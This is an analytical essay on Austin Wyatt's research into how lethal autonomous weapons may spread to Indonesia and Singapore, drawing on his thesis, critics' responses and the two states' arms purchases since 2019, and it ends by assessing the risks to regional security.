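# Austin Wyatt on the spread of lethal autonomous weapons in Southeast Asia

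## Why does Wyatt expect autonomous weapons to reach smaller states early?

Austin Wyatt, an Australian political scientist who studies how autonomous weapons spread between states, argues that lethal autonomous weapon systems will reach small and middle powers much sooner than earlier major military innovations did. These systems, called LAWS in United Nations talks, are roughly weapons that find their own targets and fire on them without a person making the decision. A middle power is a state with regional influence but without the resources of the United States or China. His two case studies are Indonesia and Singapore.

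He first made the argument at length in his doctoral thesis at the Australian Catholic University, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion* (2020). At UNSW Canberra he turned it into a book, *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* (2022), whose subtitle calls the region's states "modern Melians", after the people of a small island caught between Athens and Sparta. With Jai Galliott he also wrote an Australian Army paper, *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy* (2021), on Australia's options as a middle power. An offset is an advantage in technology or method that makes up for a lack of size or money. He joined the research organisation RAND Australia in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's profile, *Austin Wyatt*. His work since then, as listed on RAND's *Austin Wyatt* page, is mostly about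 defence budgeting and cooperation on military AI among Australia, Britain and the United States.

The thesis starts from a gap in the research on smaller states. When Wyatt surveyed the literature in 2019, most of it was about whether autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war, whether killing by machine is ethical, and whether states should ban the weapons before anyone finishes building them. The smaller body of work on security was mainly about great powers. For example, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz imagined the Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous weapons and argued that they could have made escalation more likely. Wyatt thinks this is a good argument, but he also wants to know what would have happened if Cuba had had the weapons. Southeast Asian governments were not pressing the issue themselves, and only three members of ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental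 organisation, took part in the August 2019 session of the UN expert group on LAWS.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which Wyatt wrote with Hepworth, Assaad and a fourth author, still finds no accepted standard for judging whether a given machine is a fully autonomous weapon. The most cited definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, updated in 2023. Under that definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

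Wyatt uses a similar working definition, in which a LAWS is a weapon delivery platform that can independently analyse its surroundings and make an active decision whether to fire, without human supervision or guidance. The "platform" is the vehicle or mount that carries the weapon, so a missile or a shell does not count. A landmine does not count either, because it is triggered by weight and makes no "active decision".

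Autonomy comes in degrees, so Wyatt sorts weapons by who controls their "critical functions": selecting, acquiring, tracking and attacking targets. A person controls all of these in a remote-operated combat vehicle, such as the American Predator or Reaper drone. A semi-autonomous weapon can move and engage set categories of target within boundaries that people define. His example is the American MDARS-E, a sentry robot that patrolled fenced sites and could fire pepper balls at intruders. A supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and has a short time to call it off. Some warships carry guns of this kind to defend against incoming missiles. A LAWS selects and attacks targets without a person watching.

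These distinctions have political uses. In April 2018 China announced support for a ban on the use of LAWS, which campaigners at first took as a victory. But the Chinese definition covered only weapons that nobody can switch off once activated, that kill regardless of conditions or targets, and that learn beyond what humans expect. Wyatt points out that no state is likely to want such a weapon. A government can support a ban this narrow and still continue nearly all of its existing development.

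The categories are hard to apply even to Wyatt's opening example, the Super Aegis II. This South Korean sentry gun is a 12.7mm machine gun with an electronic eye, and he pictures it guarding the Demilitarised Zone between the two Koreas. On the first page of the thesis, he describes it as one of the earliest weapons able to select, identify and engage human targets with effective independence. Later he classes it as a supervised weapon and wonders whether such machines are autonomous or only "highly automated". I think these descriptions are compatible.

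A gun may be able to fire on its own while its owners keep someone on duty to stop it, and an outsider cannot tell by looking at the gun whether anyone is supervising it.

### Who adopts a new weapon, and when

Wyatt's account rests mainly on adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz set out in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. In this theory, once a state has demonstrated a major military innovation, other states must decide how to respond, and their ability to adopt it depends on its financial intensity and their organisational capital. Financial intensity covers all the resources a state has to mobilise, well beyond the unit price. It falls when the technology has civilian uses, because civilian firms then carry part of the cost. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change how it works. Horowitz gauges it by how the force defines its main task, how much it invests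 in experiments, and how old the organisation is.

Wyatt expects autonomous weapons to spread much as cyber warfare did, only somewhat more slowly. Aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and intercontinental missiles are so expensive that few states can follow the leading state. Innovations that need specialised knowledge or a new doctrine also spread slowly, even where money is available. Nuclear weapons face both obstacles, as well as a strong cultural aversion. All three obstacles are low for cyber warfare, which spread fast.

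Wyatt cites critics of the theory, including Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who argued that it neglects international norms and a country's domestic politics and culture. He therefore adds elements of organisation theory to account for whether a society is receptive to a technology and whether its military can build training and doctrine around it. He also adds the influence of precursors, the earlier and simpler technologies through which officers and officials learn to think about a new one.

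The resulting life cycle has four phases. In the *foreshock*, a precursor appears, becomes normal and spreads. For LAWS the main precursor is the armed drone. The United States first carried out a strike with a Predator drone in late 2001. Hezbollah was flying surveillance drones within about two years, and by the time of the thesis more than 80 states had some kind of military drone.

*Innovation* comes next. It requires both an invention and a doctrine that makes good use of it, and the two can come decades apart. Wyatt's example is the tank. Britain fielded tanks in the First World War, but Germany joined them to radios, aircraft and combined-arms manoeuvre in the 1930s.

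The *response* phase begins at the demonstration point, when a state's use or display of the complete innovation forces other states to react. They can adopt it, develop a counter to it, side with the leader, ally against the leader or try to stay neutral. Smaller states could adopt the battleship and the aircraft carrier only in theory. Wyatt departs from earlier accounts because he thinks the barriers to LAWS are low enough for much smaller states to adopt the weapon, or a cruder derivative, soon after the demonstration point. The last phase, *impact*, covers the regional instability that follows, the continued refinement of the weapon and a possible shift in the balance of power.

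### Why the barriers look low

Autonomous weapons depend mainly on software, and much of that software is civilian. Wyatt writes that an autonomous weapon is, at its simplest, a computer analysing data from several conventional sensors. A drone that uses laser-scanner data to search a collapsed building for earthquake survivors could use much the same program to search a building for enemy soldiers. Satellite navigation, laser scanning and computer vision guide self-driving cars as well as military vehicles, and affordable hobby drones can already fly themselves between waypoints.

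Software also costs little to copy and is hard to embargo. Wyatt argues that sanctions can delay North Korea's supply of missile components and high-grade fuel, but very little can stop the country from stealing navigation code from a commercial drone or self-driving car company and putting it on an armed machine.

Autonomous systems can use existing weapons. Armed drones fire the same Hellfire missiles as Apache helicopters, and militaries have used versions of the Super Aegis II's machine gun for about sixty years. States can also start with semi-autonomous or supervised systems, which are much less technically demanding than fully autonomous ones. States that cannot build such systems can buy them. By the end of 2017, ten states, including Myanmar, Nigeria and Turkmenistan, had acquired armed drones from China.

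Wyatt adds two caveats. Machine learning needs large amounts of task-specific data, so the makers of a torpedo designed to recognise enemy ships need data on those ships before the war begins, and they may not be able to get it. Military machines must also be far more durable than civilian ones and better protected against electronic warfare.

He then hypothesises that a state following a first mover will need a low level of resources to adopt LAWS, while the first developers need a medium to high level. He expects the follower to need low organisational capacity to copy parts of the first mover's way of using the weapons, and a medium level to devise new ways of using them.

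Wyatt's expectation rests partly on assumptions that export controls like those on nuclear weapons will not be introduced or will not work, that states will sell complete systems to friendly states, and that lethal autonomous weapons will not become too complex for developing states to mass-produce or for smaller ones to replicate. The last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. He supports it mainly with the record of drones, which is mixed. Most of the roughly 80 states with drones had only unarmed surveillance models. By his own count, Myanmar was the only Southeast Asian state to have adopted armed ones, and he concedes that the organisational demands look heavier when simple unarmed aircraft are excluded. The spread of drones is therefore decent evidence that smaller states will get some autonomous systems early, but weaker evidence that those systems will be armed.

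### What the cost figures can carry

Wyatt emphasises the rising cost of crewed aircraft. In 2018/19 the F-35 fighter took 27.5% of the Australian Defence Force's capital expenditure, more than four times what the force spent on acquiring its new multi-role helicopters. He argues that as technology spreads faster, the advantage gained from such spending fades sooner. This gives middle powers a reason to spend on uncrewed machines instead, which need fewer people and, because nobody is aboard, less stealth and armour.

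The 27.5% is one programme's share of one year's budget, not a unit price, and there is no accompanying price for an uncrewed machine that does the F-35's job. The figure shows why a defence ministry might look for something cheaper, but not whether a cheaper alternative exists. Comparing a shop-bought quadcopter with a Reaper has the same problem. Wyatt notes that some civilian drones can now operate more autonomously than the first Reapers could, but he also says that nobody can seriously compare commercial drones with military models. Drones save money on protection, but he describes them as far more vulnerable than crewed aircraft to air defences and electronic warfare, so a force that expects to lose them has to budget for replacements.

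When the book came out, Wyatt told UNSW that autonomous weapons were controversial applications of technologies "that remain expensive". He was explaining why the debate focuses on great powers, but the remark seems to conflict with his argument that the barriers to entry are low. The two are consistent if whoever develops the weapons first bears most of the expense, as his estimate implies.

### Data networks and long range

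Wyatt responds to unnamed scholars who doubt that drones of any kind will matter much in Southeast Asia, because states there lack the data infrastructure to use them as the United States does. His own figures support their point. Only the United States could run drones on an intercontinental scale, and even the US Air Force found that it needed 83 people to process the information from a single Reaper flight. By 2012 it had a backlog of more than 400,000 hours of footage.

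Wyatt accepts all of that, but he disputes that a state needs such a network, or a sophisticated arms industry, to use uncrewed weapons effectively. Indonesia and Singapore need to be able to threaten real harm close to home, not to fight on another continent, and relatively simple machines, bought or copied, might be enough for that.

Wyatt's reply works against the objection as he states it, but his own caveat about training data points to a gap. A weapon that interprets its own sensor readings should need fewer analysts after the flight, but somebody must first have collected the right data to train it. A small state will often have to get that from the seller, along with spare parts and maintenance. Wyatt notes that drone exporters use the supply of parts and maintenance to gain influence over how buyers use their drones. Smaller states may therefore get autonomous weapons early but still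 depend on the seller to use them.

Joshua Goldfarb, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, raises a separate problem in his review of *The Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Diffusion* for Air University Press. He accepts that the autonomy may be inexpensive, but argues that the hardware needed to affect a whole region, such as long-endurance aircraft and ships, hypersonic weapons and space systems, will stay costly. A gun like the one in Wyatt's opening is much cheaper and easier to automate, but its effect is local.

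How much this weakens Wyatt's argument depends on which weapons must spread for it to hold. Paul O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, divide LAWS into three classes in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*. "Minimum viable product" weapons are homemade from commercial parts. They are the most likely to spread, including to armed groups, but they are fragile, and individually they make little difference to a modern military. "Military off the shelf" weapons are already spreading fast to anyone with the money, and they have more effect, especially in large numbers. "Boutique" weapons, built for particular targets such as part of an enemy's strategic defences, are the most destabilising, but they are so expensive that they are unlikely for now to spread beyond the wealthiest states.

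Goldfarb is right about the boutique class, and Wyatt is right that homemade weapons will spread. They disagree about the military off-the-shelf class, where a weapon can be both affordable to a middle power and dangerous enough to worry a neighbour. Wyatt's case looks reasonably strong there, since he never assumed that Singapore would have to invent what it could buy. But RUSI adds a condition that he emphasises less: a weapon spreads only if it is better than the alternatives. In both the homemade and off-the-shelf classes, advanced conventional weapons are often still better, so a state that could get an autonomous weapon early may sensibly spend the money on something else.

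### Has the demonstration point passed?

In 2019 Wyatt judged that the technology for autonomous weapons was incomplete and the doctrine immature. Machines could already move on their own, most easily in the air and at sea, and could engage a target that a human had designated, but they could not reliably identify targets in a ground battle. Software could recognize a person walking or raising their arms, for instance, but could not determine whether that person intended to surrender.

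Reports since then suggest some use in combat. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* mentions Kargu-2 attack drones that allegedly hunted retreating soldiers in Libya in March 2020, and Saker Scout quadcopters that reportedly carried out limited strikes on Russian forces in Ukraine without human oversight. Such claims are hard to verify because an observer of a strike cannot see whether a person was supervising the weapon.

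Even if both reports are accurate, the strikes in Libya and Ukraine would not reach the demonstration point by the standard of Wyatt's tank example, because a few unsupervised strikes are an invention in use and not yet a new way of fighting. They would correspond to the first British tanks, with the equivalent of 1939 still to come. In his drone example, Wyatt puts the demonstration point at the first strike by an armed Predator. By that lower standard, one openly acknowledged autonomous strike might be enough. He does not clearly say which standard LAWS must meet.

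Goldfarb's review for Air University Press, which cites correspondence from March 2025, still places the demonstration phase in the future, though "very near". Hepworth and colleagues, writing a year later, have no benchmark for certifying that it has arrived, so the stricter demonstration point has probably not passed. It may also never have a clear date. Wyatt describes autonomy as a capability, not a discrete weapon, and software updates can gradually add a capability to existing machines while states react throughout.

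Wyatt's assumption that development would concentrate on reusable platforms already looks doubtful. He reasoned that full autonomy would give a single-use munition little advantage over a supervised version. Goldfarb expects the breakthrough to come from combining maturing AI with loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. If Goldfarb is right, autonomy will arrive first in some of the cheaper weapons. That would weaken Wyatt's assumption but support his claim that smaller states will get autonomous weapons early.

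## How able are Indonesia and Singapore to adopt these weapons?

In the central chapters of his thesis, Wyatt examines whether Indonesia and Singapore could maintain lethal autonomous weapons, train people to work with them and decide what they are for. Even cheap weapons would be useless to a military that could not do these things. He treats both states as possible "fast followers", which might adopt the weapons soon after a great power has demonstrated them, and does not expect either to build the first one.

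Wyatt compares the two countries qualitatively, relying almost entirely on public documents up to mid-2019: defence white papers, budgets, speeches, military journals, and reports by think tanks and market analysts. Singapore publishes little about how it divides its defence budget, so he fills the gaps with commercial estimates.

Wyatt chose Indonesia and Singapore because they are influential in the region and have the largest defence budgets in ASEAN, but arm themselves differently. Between 2013 and 2017, Singapore bought 70% of its imported arms from the United States. Indonesia's three largest suppliers, Britain, the United States and South Korea, together provided only 45% of its arms imports. Indonesian officials spread their purchases because Britain and the United States have both cut off arms sales over the country's human rights record.

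Wyatt assesses each state on five variables. The threat environment covers what defence planners fear and how those fears affect what they buy. Resource capacity covers military spending, the domestic arms industry and access to foreign arms. Organisational capital comes from Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. Domestic receptiveness is whether the public would accept the weapons, or at least not stop the government from getting them. The fifth variable, which he calls "operational praxis", is the ability to devise a way of fighting with a new weapon or to copy someone else's.

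Organisational capital has three parts. *Critical task focus* is what a military regards as its main job. *Investment in experimentation* is the money, laboratories and skilled people it has for trying out new weapons and methods. *Organisational age* is the time since the military lost a major war or the country changed its regime, so a force with a long history can still count as young. When assessing organisational age, Wyatt also looks at relations between officers and the civilian government, which he finds more informative because neither country has recently fought a major war against another state.

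His ratings come out as follows:

| | Indonesia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Financial capacity | Medium | Medium |
| Domestic arms industry | Low | High |
| Access to foreign arms | Medium | Medium |
| Critical task focus | Internal conflict and non-state threats; army-dominated | Regional and internal security; deterrence through a technological edge |
| Investment in experimentation | Low | High |
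| Organisational age | Little experience of interstate war; weak civilian influence | Hierarchical; three earlier reorganisations |
| Ability to develop or copy ways of fighting | Improving with equipment; little record of copying doctrine | Strong record of adapting foreign concepts |
| Domestic receptiveness | Anticipated yes | Anticipated yes |

Wyatt makes these judgements without numerical cut-offs and gives no rule for combining them, which matters most for Indonesia. He estimates that a follower needs few resources and, if it copies others, little organisational capacity. Indonesia, with medium finances and a growing ability to absorb foreign equipment, would seem to qualify. Yet he concludes that it cannot become an early adopter of full LAWS and should aim for semi-autonomous and supervised weapons.

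One problem is that a single set of ratings covers types of autonomous weapon that, as RUSI points out, differ greatly in the demands they place on their users. Indonesia might be able to run a sentry gun but not a long-range strike aircraft.

### Similar budgets, different industries

Indonesia and Singapore have equal ratings for finance. Although Indonesia has more than 261 million people and Singapore is a city-state, their defence budgets in 2017 were similar, at about $9 billion for Indonesia and $10.2 billion for Singapore. Singapore was spending 3.2% of its GDP on defence, and Indonesia only 0.8%. Indonesian military spending had risen by 122% in a decade, so Wyatt expects Singapore's lead to shrink.

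The gap between the two militaries is larger in money for new equipment than in total budgets. In 2018 Indonesia put roughly $1.16 billion into research, development and procurement, while Singapore put in about $2.18 billion. Indonesian planners also cannot fully count on proposed funding. The revised 2017 defence budget was 11.8% lower than the proposal.

Indonesia's arms industry consists mainly of state firms that make less advanced equipment. In 2016 the head of PT Pindad, which makes land weapons, said the industry would need five to ten years before it could produce globally competitive advanced platforms. Senior officers do not trust the industry much, and in 2017 the military bought Italian helicopters even though a state firm made a similar model.

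Indonesia has been better at copying weapons than at inventing them. Its law requires foreign sellers of expensive arms to transfer technology, and about five years after the military bought German armoured vehicles, the arms maker Pindad could offer a medium tank it had developed with a Turkish firm. Indonesia likewise went from buying Dutch-designed corvettes to building an updated version under licence at the state shipyard. In late 2018 a small Indonesian company and the defence ministry's research agency demonstrated a prototype sentry gun, apparently a supervised one. Wyatt thinks Indonesia could eventually produce an autonomous weapon in the same way, probably under licence. His "low" rating therefore seems fair for invention but a little harsh for copying, which matters more for a country that follows others in adopting weapons.

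Singapore's industry is much stronger than Indonesia's. The state-owned ST Engineering was the world's 57th-largest arms company in 2017, although arms made up only about a third of its sales. It concentrates on niche products and on upgrading imported equipment, such as the American F-5 fighter, to which Singaporean firms added new weapons and navigation systems. Wyatt says that Singapore could make autonomous military technology, perhaps even weapons, but that its arms production did not yet reflect this, so the "high" rating refers to the industry's potential.

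### Which military is readier to change?

The Indonesian army dominates the armed forces and sees its main job as holding the country together. It posts soldiers alongside civilian officials down to the village level. If an enemy invaded, the army would fight a guerrilla war in the outer islands to gain time for a final defence of Java. Civilian leaders have been more interested in making Indonesia a maritime power that can act further afield.

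Both groups could use autonomous systems, but they need different ones. The army's priorities favour simple aircraft and boats for surveillance, border protection and anti-piracy work. Wyatt argues that the military would get more from a small loitering munition like the American Switchblade than from a long-range strike drone like Britain's Taranis. He doubts that civilian leaders could push the generals towards anything more ambitious, because retired officers hold senior posts in political parties and the military has unusual influence over the defence ministry.

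Experimentation is weak too. A 2012 law committed 5% of future defence budgets to research and development, but Wyatt still finds chronic underinvestment and a shortage of skilled researchers. Apart from the sentry gun, the only public evidence he found of autonomy research at the ministry's agency was two papers for an internal seminar in August 2018.

Singapore's military, by contrast, treats adopting new technology as part of its main task. The country became independent in 1965 with one infantry regiment, much larger neighbours and no room to retreat. Its first strategy was to be a "poisoned shrimp", which would badly hurt any bigger animal that swallowed it. In the 1980s it moved to a "porcupine" strategy, which called for the ability to strike an attacker first, and later to a "dolphin" strategy, which relies on networked forces and diplomacy. Wyatt finds that the military's strictly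 defined task has encouraged innovation, because Singapore's planners made a technological edge part of it, whereas Horowitz argued that such a task can hold innovation back.

Each change also drew on someone else's ideas. Israeli advisers helped shape Singapore's early force, and its planners later adapted networked warfare from American operations in the Gulf War and Kosovo. A fast follower needs this ability to adapt what others have developed. But the changes all came from the top, and Wyatt describes a strict hierarchy with little real debate about strategy. Singapore may therefore be good at adapting proven weapons but slow to see the value of unproven ones.

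Singapore's "high" rating for experimentation mostly reflects its money and institutions. DSO National Laboratories, its largest defence research agency, has more than 1,500 engineers and scientists, and research and development took about $340 million of the 2018 budget. One of Wyatt's budget figures must be wrong. He writes that the directorate set up in 2004 to challenge established strategy received an estimated S$8.25 billion in its first year, but Singapore's whole defence budget was only S$14.2 billion thirteen years later. The rating does not depend on that figure, but the error is a reason to be careful with his other budget details.

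### Would the public object?

Wyatt has the least evidence on domestic receptiveness. He found no survey of Indonesian or Singaporean opinion on autonomous weapons, so he uses indirect evidence. In a 2014 Pew poll, 74% of Indonesians opposed American drone strikes. An institute at Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in November 2018. He also looks at the share of Indonesian businesses that use artificial intelligence, which one report put at 65% and another at 24.6%.

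In his Indonesian chapter, Wyatt concludes from indirect evidence that the public is unlikely to support deploying autonomous weapons. Yet in his later comparison, he lists public support as "Anticipated Yes". The two judgements are compatible only if "yes" means that people would not stop the government, and most of his reasoning in the comparison is about whether they would. He notes that both governments had allowed official use of drones without notable protest, and that both militaries can make decisions with little public scrutiny. In Singapore, the ruling party has also long persuaded voters to accept high defence spending.

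On that reading, the variable measures how free a government is to ignore public opinion, which is useful but different from acceptance. The Pew result is weak evidence of either, because someone who opposes American strikes abroad may not object to an Indonesian drone looking for pirates in Indonesian waters.

### Five possible responses

Wyatt then considers which of the five responses to a demonstration of LAWS would suit each state. A state can adopt the weapons, perhaps only in simpler versions. It can develop a counter-innovation, a cheaper technology that blunts the leader's advantage, like the missiles that China and Russia designed to destroy American aircraft carriers. It can form a balancing alliance with other smaller states, or "bandwagon" with the leader for protection and better access to the technology. It can also stay neutral and let others settle the new balance of power,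 but then it has little say in the result. States often combine several of these responses.

For Indonesia, Wyatt favours limited adoption, neutrality and a balancing alliance, either within ASEAN or with other states of the global south. Limited adoption would mostly mean using machines under human supervision, for example for surveillance and supplying remote islands. Indonesia could buy supervised weapons ready-made from a friendly state, or fit robotic pilots to some of its ageing aircraft. Neutrality would give it time to modernise. Working with its neighbours would let it share the cost of buying drones and training people to use them, though Wyatt warns that shared technology could also reach armed groups.

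Indonesia could supplement its approach with counter-innovation. It already makes a small drone, the Wulung, and could buy more capable ones abroad. Wyatt mentions the Chinese CH-4, which has roughly the same specifications as the American Reaper and is much easier to buy. He rejects bandwagoning because siding with either China or the United States would damage relations with the other. China is Indonesia's largest trading partner, and the United States provides some of its weapons and military technology.

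Wyatt thinks Singapore would do best to develop, copy and buy a limited selection of autonomous systems while staying neutral between the great powers and keeping up regional security cooperation. Its military had already deployed three unmanned watchtowers, which need a third fewer people than ordinary ones. In 2005 its navy became one of the first to use an uncrewed surface vessel, the Israeli-designed Protector, and he notes that Singapore later armed platforms of this kind. In 2017 the manufacturer demonstrated a version that can fire missiles. Singapore also planned a class of warships, due by 2030, to act as "motherships" for uncrewed craft.

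These systems would help Singapore cope with an ageing population that leaves its military short of recruits. Wyatt expects it to prefer short- and medium-range machines and to leave its longer-range drones unarmed, to avoid alarming its neighbours, though he thinks it might arm smaller ones. In 2018 a Singaporean firm announced the Stinger, a four-rotor drone with a light machine gun that would attack targets after a soldier designated them. Bandwagoning is again the worst option, because the United States is Singapore's main arms supplier and China is its largest trading partner. Siding openly with China would also make Singapore's neighbours more suspicious of a city-state with an ethnic Chinese majority.

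The two recommendations are surprisingly similar, given how different the ratings are. Both states should adopt a little, stay neutral and cooperate with their neighbours, though Singapore should adopt more than Indonesia. The shared parts seem to follow from geography and trade, and so would apply even if Indonesia had Singapore's laboratories.

### How far two cases reach

Singapore and Indonesia are ASEAN's two largest military spenders, so Singapore's success would not show that Laos or Cambodia could do the same. The Indonesian result is more informative about poorer states, because if the region's second-largest defence budget cannot sustain much research, smaller ones probably cannot either.

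But poorer states can buy weapons without developing them, and by Wyatt's count Myanmar was the only ASEAN member with armed drones. That suggests a government's reasons for wanting a weapon can matter more than its capacity to adopt one. Wyatt's own study of how drones had spread in the region supports this, since he found that threats, regional tensions and the military's main task affected success more than cost did. Unfortunately, the threat environment is the only one of his five variables that he describes but does not grade.

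### What they have acquired since 2019

Indonesia and Singapore's later purchases are a rough test of whether Wyatt understood how their militaries buy equipment. They cannot yet show whether he was right about LAWS, because the purchases were remote-operated drones and crewed ships and aircraft.

Indonesia has gone further with armed drones than Wyatt expected. Its air force began receiving CH-4s from China in 2019, just as his evidence ends. In August 2023 Indonesia bought 12 Anka drones from Turkey for its air force, army and navy, as Tarigan reported in *Indonesia buys 12 Anka drones from Turkey's TAI business* (2023). The Anka comes in armed and unarmed versions. In February 2025 the Turkish company Baykar and the Indonesian firm Republikorp agreed on a joint venture to produce two armed models, the Bayraktar TB3 and the Akıncı.

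The progress of the newer plans is less clear. The headline of Yeni Akit's *İki dev Müslüman ülkeye savunma çıkarması yaptık* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report from December, still lists the TB3 and the armed Anka as "on the table" in Turkey's dealings with two Muslim countries, one of them Indonesia. That wording describes talks rather than orders, and the headline does not specify which aircraft are under discussion with which country.

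Wyatt predicted how Indonesia would buy weapons more accurately than he predicted who would sell them. He expected uncrewed systems to come mainly from the United States, Russia, China and Israel, and named Russia's Su-57 as the obvious next fighter for Indonesia. Instead, Indonesia signed agreements for Turkish fighters and frigates in July 2025. According to *Turkey, Indonesia sign multibillion-dollar warplane, frigate deals* (Yaylali, 2025), the agreements include technology transfer and cooperation in engineering and manufacturing. Indonesia's medium tank came from the same approach of buying first and learning to build later.

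The choice of drones fits Wyatt's account less well. Baykar designed the TB3 to fly from ships with short decks, which suits the civilian leaders' maritime ambitions better than the army's concern with internal security. Wyatt may have overestimated how firmly the army's priorities would limit what Indonesia buys. His low ratings for industry and experimentation have held up better. In August 2026, the Indonesian defence ministry was still preparing measures to speed up drone development, according to Antara News' *Defense Ministry maps out eight steps to expedite drone development* (2026).

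Wyatt classes buying remote-operated drones as counter-innovation, but he also treats experience with them as a step towards adopting autonomous ones. An Indonesian drone purchase can therefore count as evidence of either counter-innovation or adoption, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

His forecasts for Singapore are safer because many restate plans the military had already announced. Singapore ordered six of the motherships from ST Engineering in 2023. The order shows that the government kept to its plan, but it is only weak support for the five variables.

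Wyatt's prediction that Singapore will hold back from openly offensive autonomous weapons is a better test. It applies only if Singapore's rivals do not adopt armed autonomous systems widely or in a threatening way. Indonesia's armed drones do not amount to such adoption, since people still control them and Indonesia has many uses for them at home. But a software update could make them more autonomous without Singapore's planners noticing.

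## What would their spread do to security in Southeast Asia?

Wyatt expects Southeast Asia to become more dangerous because defence planners would have to guess what a neighbour's drones can do. A software update could make the drones more autonomous without anyone noticing. In his thesis, he examines the effects on the region's states and on the rivalry between the United States and China. In a later article, he considers how the weapons would affect power within a country.

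### Suspicion between neighbours

In a security dilemma, one state arms to make itself safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and the first state ends up no better off. Wyatt's clearest example is Singapore, whose deterrent depends on a technological edge. If autonomous weapons spread as easily as he expects, a neighbour could soon buy or copy something comparable. Singapore would then improve its weapons to restore its lead, and its neighbours would see a new threat and arm again.

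Wyatt thinks middle powers are especially sensitive to this because they usually know whom they might have to fight. They also cannot inspect each other's software. If Singapore said its patrol boats fired only on a human order, Indonesian planners would have no good way to check, and cautious ones would assume the boats could fire without one.

Wyatt is careful with the phrase "arms race", which has no agreed definition. Some states buy weapons mainly to modernise or to support local industry, and would do so even without a rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) rejects the label for military AI in general but still considers it dangerous, because governments that believe they are in a race may test their systems less thoroughly. In Southeast Asia, poor testing could matter more than the number of weapons, since a poorly tested weapon is more likely to fire at the wrong target.

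Mutual wariness can also slow the cycle, though Wyatt gives this little weight. He finds that Indonesia and Singapore's wariness of each other has historically discouraged both from buying overly aggressive weapons. A government that expects its neighbour to respond may decide not to provoke it. But this works only if the neighbour can see the restraint, so the effect is likely to be weaker for autonomy, which is harder to see, than it has been for armed drones.

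### Clashes that neither side intended

Wyatt describes three ways the weapons could lead to conflict by accident or miscalculation. One is that leaders might use force more readily if they thought machines made it bloodless. He thinks this belief is false, but a government could still use it to justify an attack it had not thought through.

Uncrewed machines are also expendable and easy to disown, so a government might send one over a disputed island when it would not risk a pilot. The region has no settled customs for how to respond if the other side destroys or captures the machine. Wyatt imagines Singapore shooting down an Indonesian drone in unclear circumstances and warns that Indonesia might retaliate. He concedes that recent cases between Turkey and Russia, and between Iran and the United States, did not lead to an armed response.

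Those cases suggest that governments forgive the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a pilot. Wyatt relies on the same idea when he lists, among the benefits of uncrewed craft, that they are a less risky way to assert a territorial claim than sending a warship. He does not reconcile the two points, but both could be true if each incident became less dangerous while incidents became more common. If drones halved the chance that an intrusion would escalate but tripled the number of intrusions, there would be one and a half times as many escalations as before. Wyatt has no such figures for Southeast Asia, so drones could either increase or reduce the number of escalations there. He adds that even an incident that ends peacefully leaves resentment and makes it harder for a government to back down the next time.

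Wyatt has more evidence for the remaining danger, that a weapon malfunctions or misidentifies its target. He cites a South African anti-aircraft gun that malfunctioned in 2007 and fired on its own crew, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14, as well as a naval example from the Gulf War.

On 25 February 1991 the American battleship USS Missouri was shelling the coast of Kuwait, with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. Iraqi forces had fired two missiles at the Missouri before dawn, and a British destroyer had shot one down. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes what happened that afternoon. The crew of another British ship, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited, and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri launched chaff, material that confuses radar. The Jarrett's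 Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, was already set to "auto-engage". It locked onto the chaff and fired, and some of its 20mm rounds hit the Missouri. The US Navy later reported only "superficial damage".

This incident began with a human mistake, though Wyatt presents it as a machine's. Exeter's crew misread the smoke, and the Phalanx then treated a decoy as a missile. Wyatt's main point still holds, because a person who knew that the Missouri had just launched chaff would have had a good reason not to shoot, and the gun didn't have that information.

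The two ships belonged to the same navy, so the mistake did not start a fight. If the same burst had hit a foreign patrol ship in disputed waters, its captain would not have known whether an officer or a computer had chosen to fire. Wyatt recommends supervised weapons for Indonesia, but the Phalanx was also technically under human supervision, which does not help much if the gun fires before the person on watch understands what it is firing at.

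Software can contribute to accidents even when it doesn't control a weapon. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024). The article traces such accidents to choices that software designers made years, sometimes decades, earlier. A navy that buys its weapons abroad may know little about those choices.

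Wyatt also worries that an autonomous weapon might classify a show of force as an attack, when a human crew can usually tell the difference. Russian fighters sometimes fly provocatively close to American patrol aircraft, and in 2019 South Korean aircraft fired more than 300 warning shots near a Russian military aircraft that had entered their airspace. Two autonomous weapons patrolling the same waters could even start shooting at each other and draw in the crews nearby. Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, similarly warns in *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* that once autonomous systems face each other in places like the South China Sea, political leaders may have only seconds to intervene.

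### Cheaper patrols

Southeast Asian states have too few ships to watch their large areas of sea. Wyatt thinks uncrewed craft could help, and cites an Australian comparison of two American surveillance aircraft. The uncrewed Triton covered almost 10 square kilometres more per dollar of operating cost than the crewed Poseidon, but the size of that improvement can't be judged without the Poseidon's own figure. The Wave Glider, a small uncrewed vessel, can patrol with cameras and sonar for up to a year at a fraction of the cost of a crewed patrol boat.

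Wyatt imagines a Wave Glider spotting a suspicious ship in remote waters and alerting ReCAAP, the regional anti-piracy organisation, which would then coordinate a response. Neighbours might share these uncrewed vessels more willingly than crewed warships, because they need less secrecy and cause less political offence. The shared vessels could then follow pirates and smugglers across maritime borders, where a single country's navy would have to stop.

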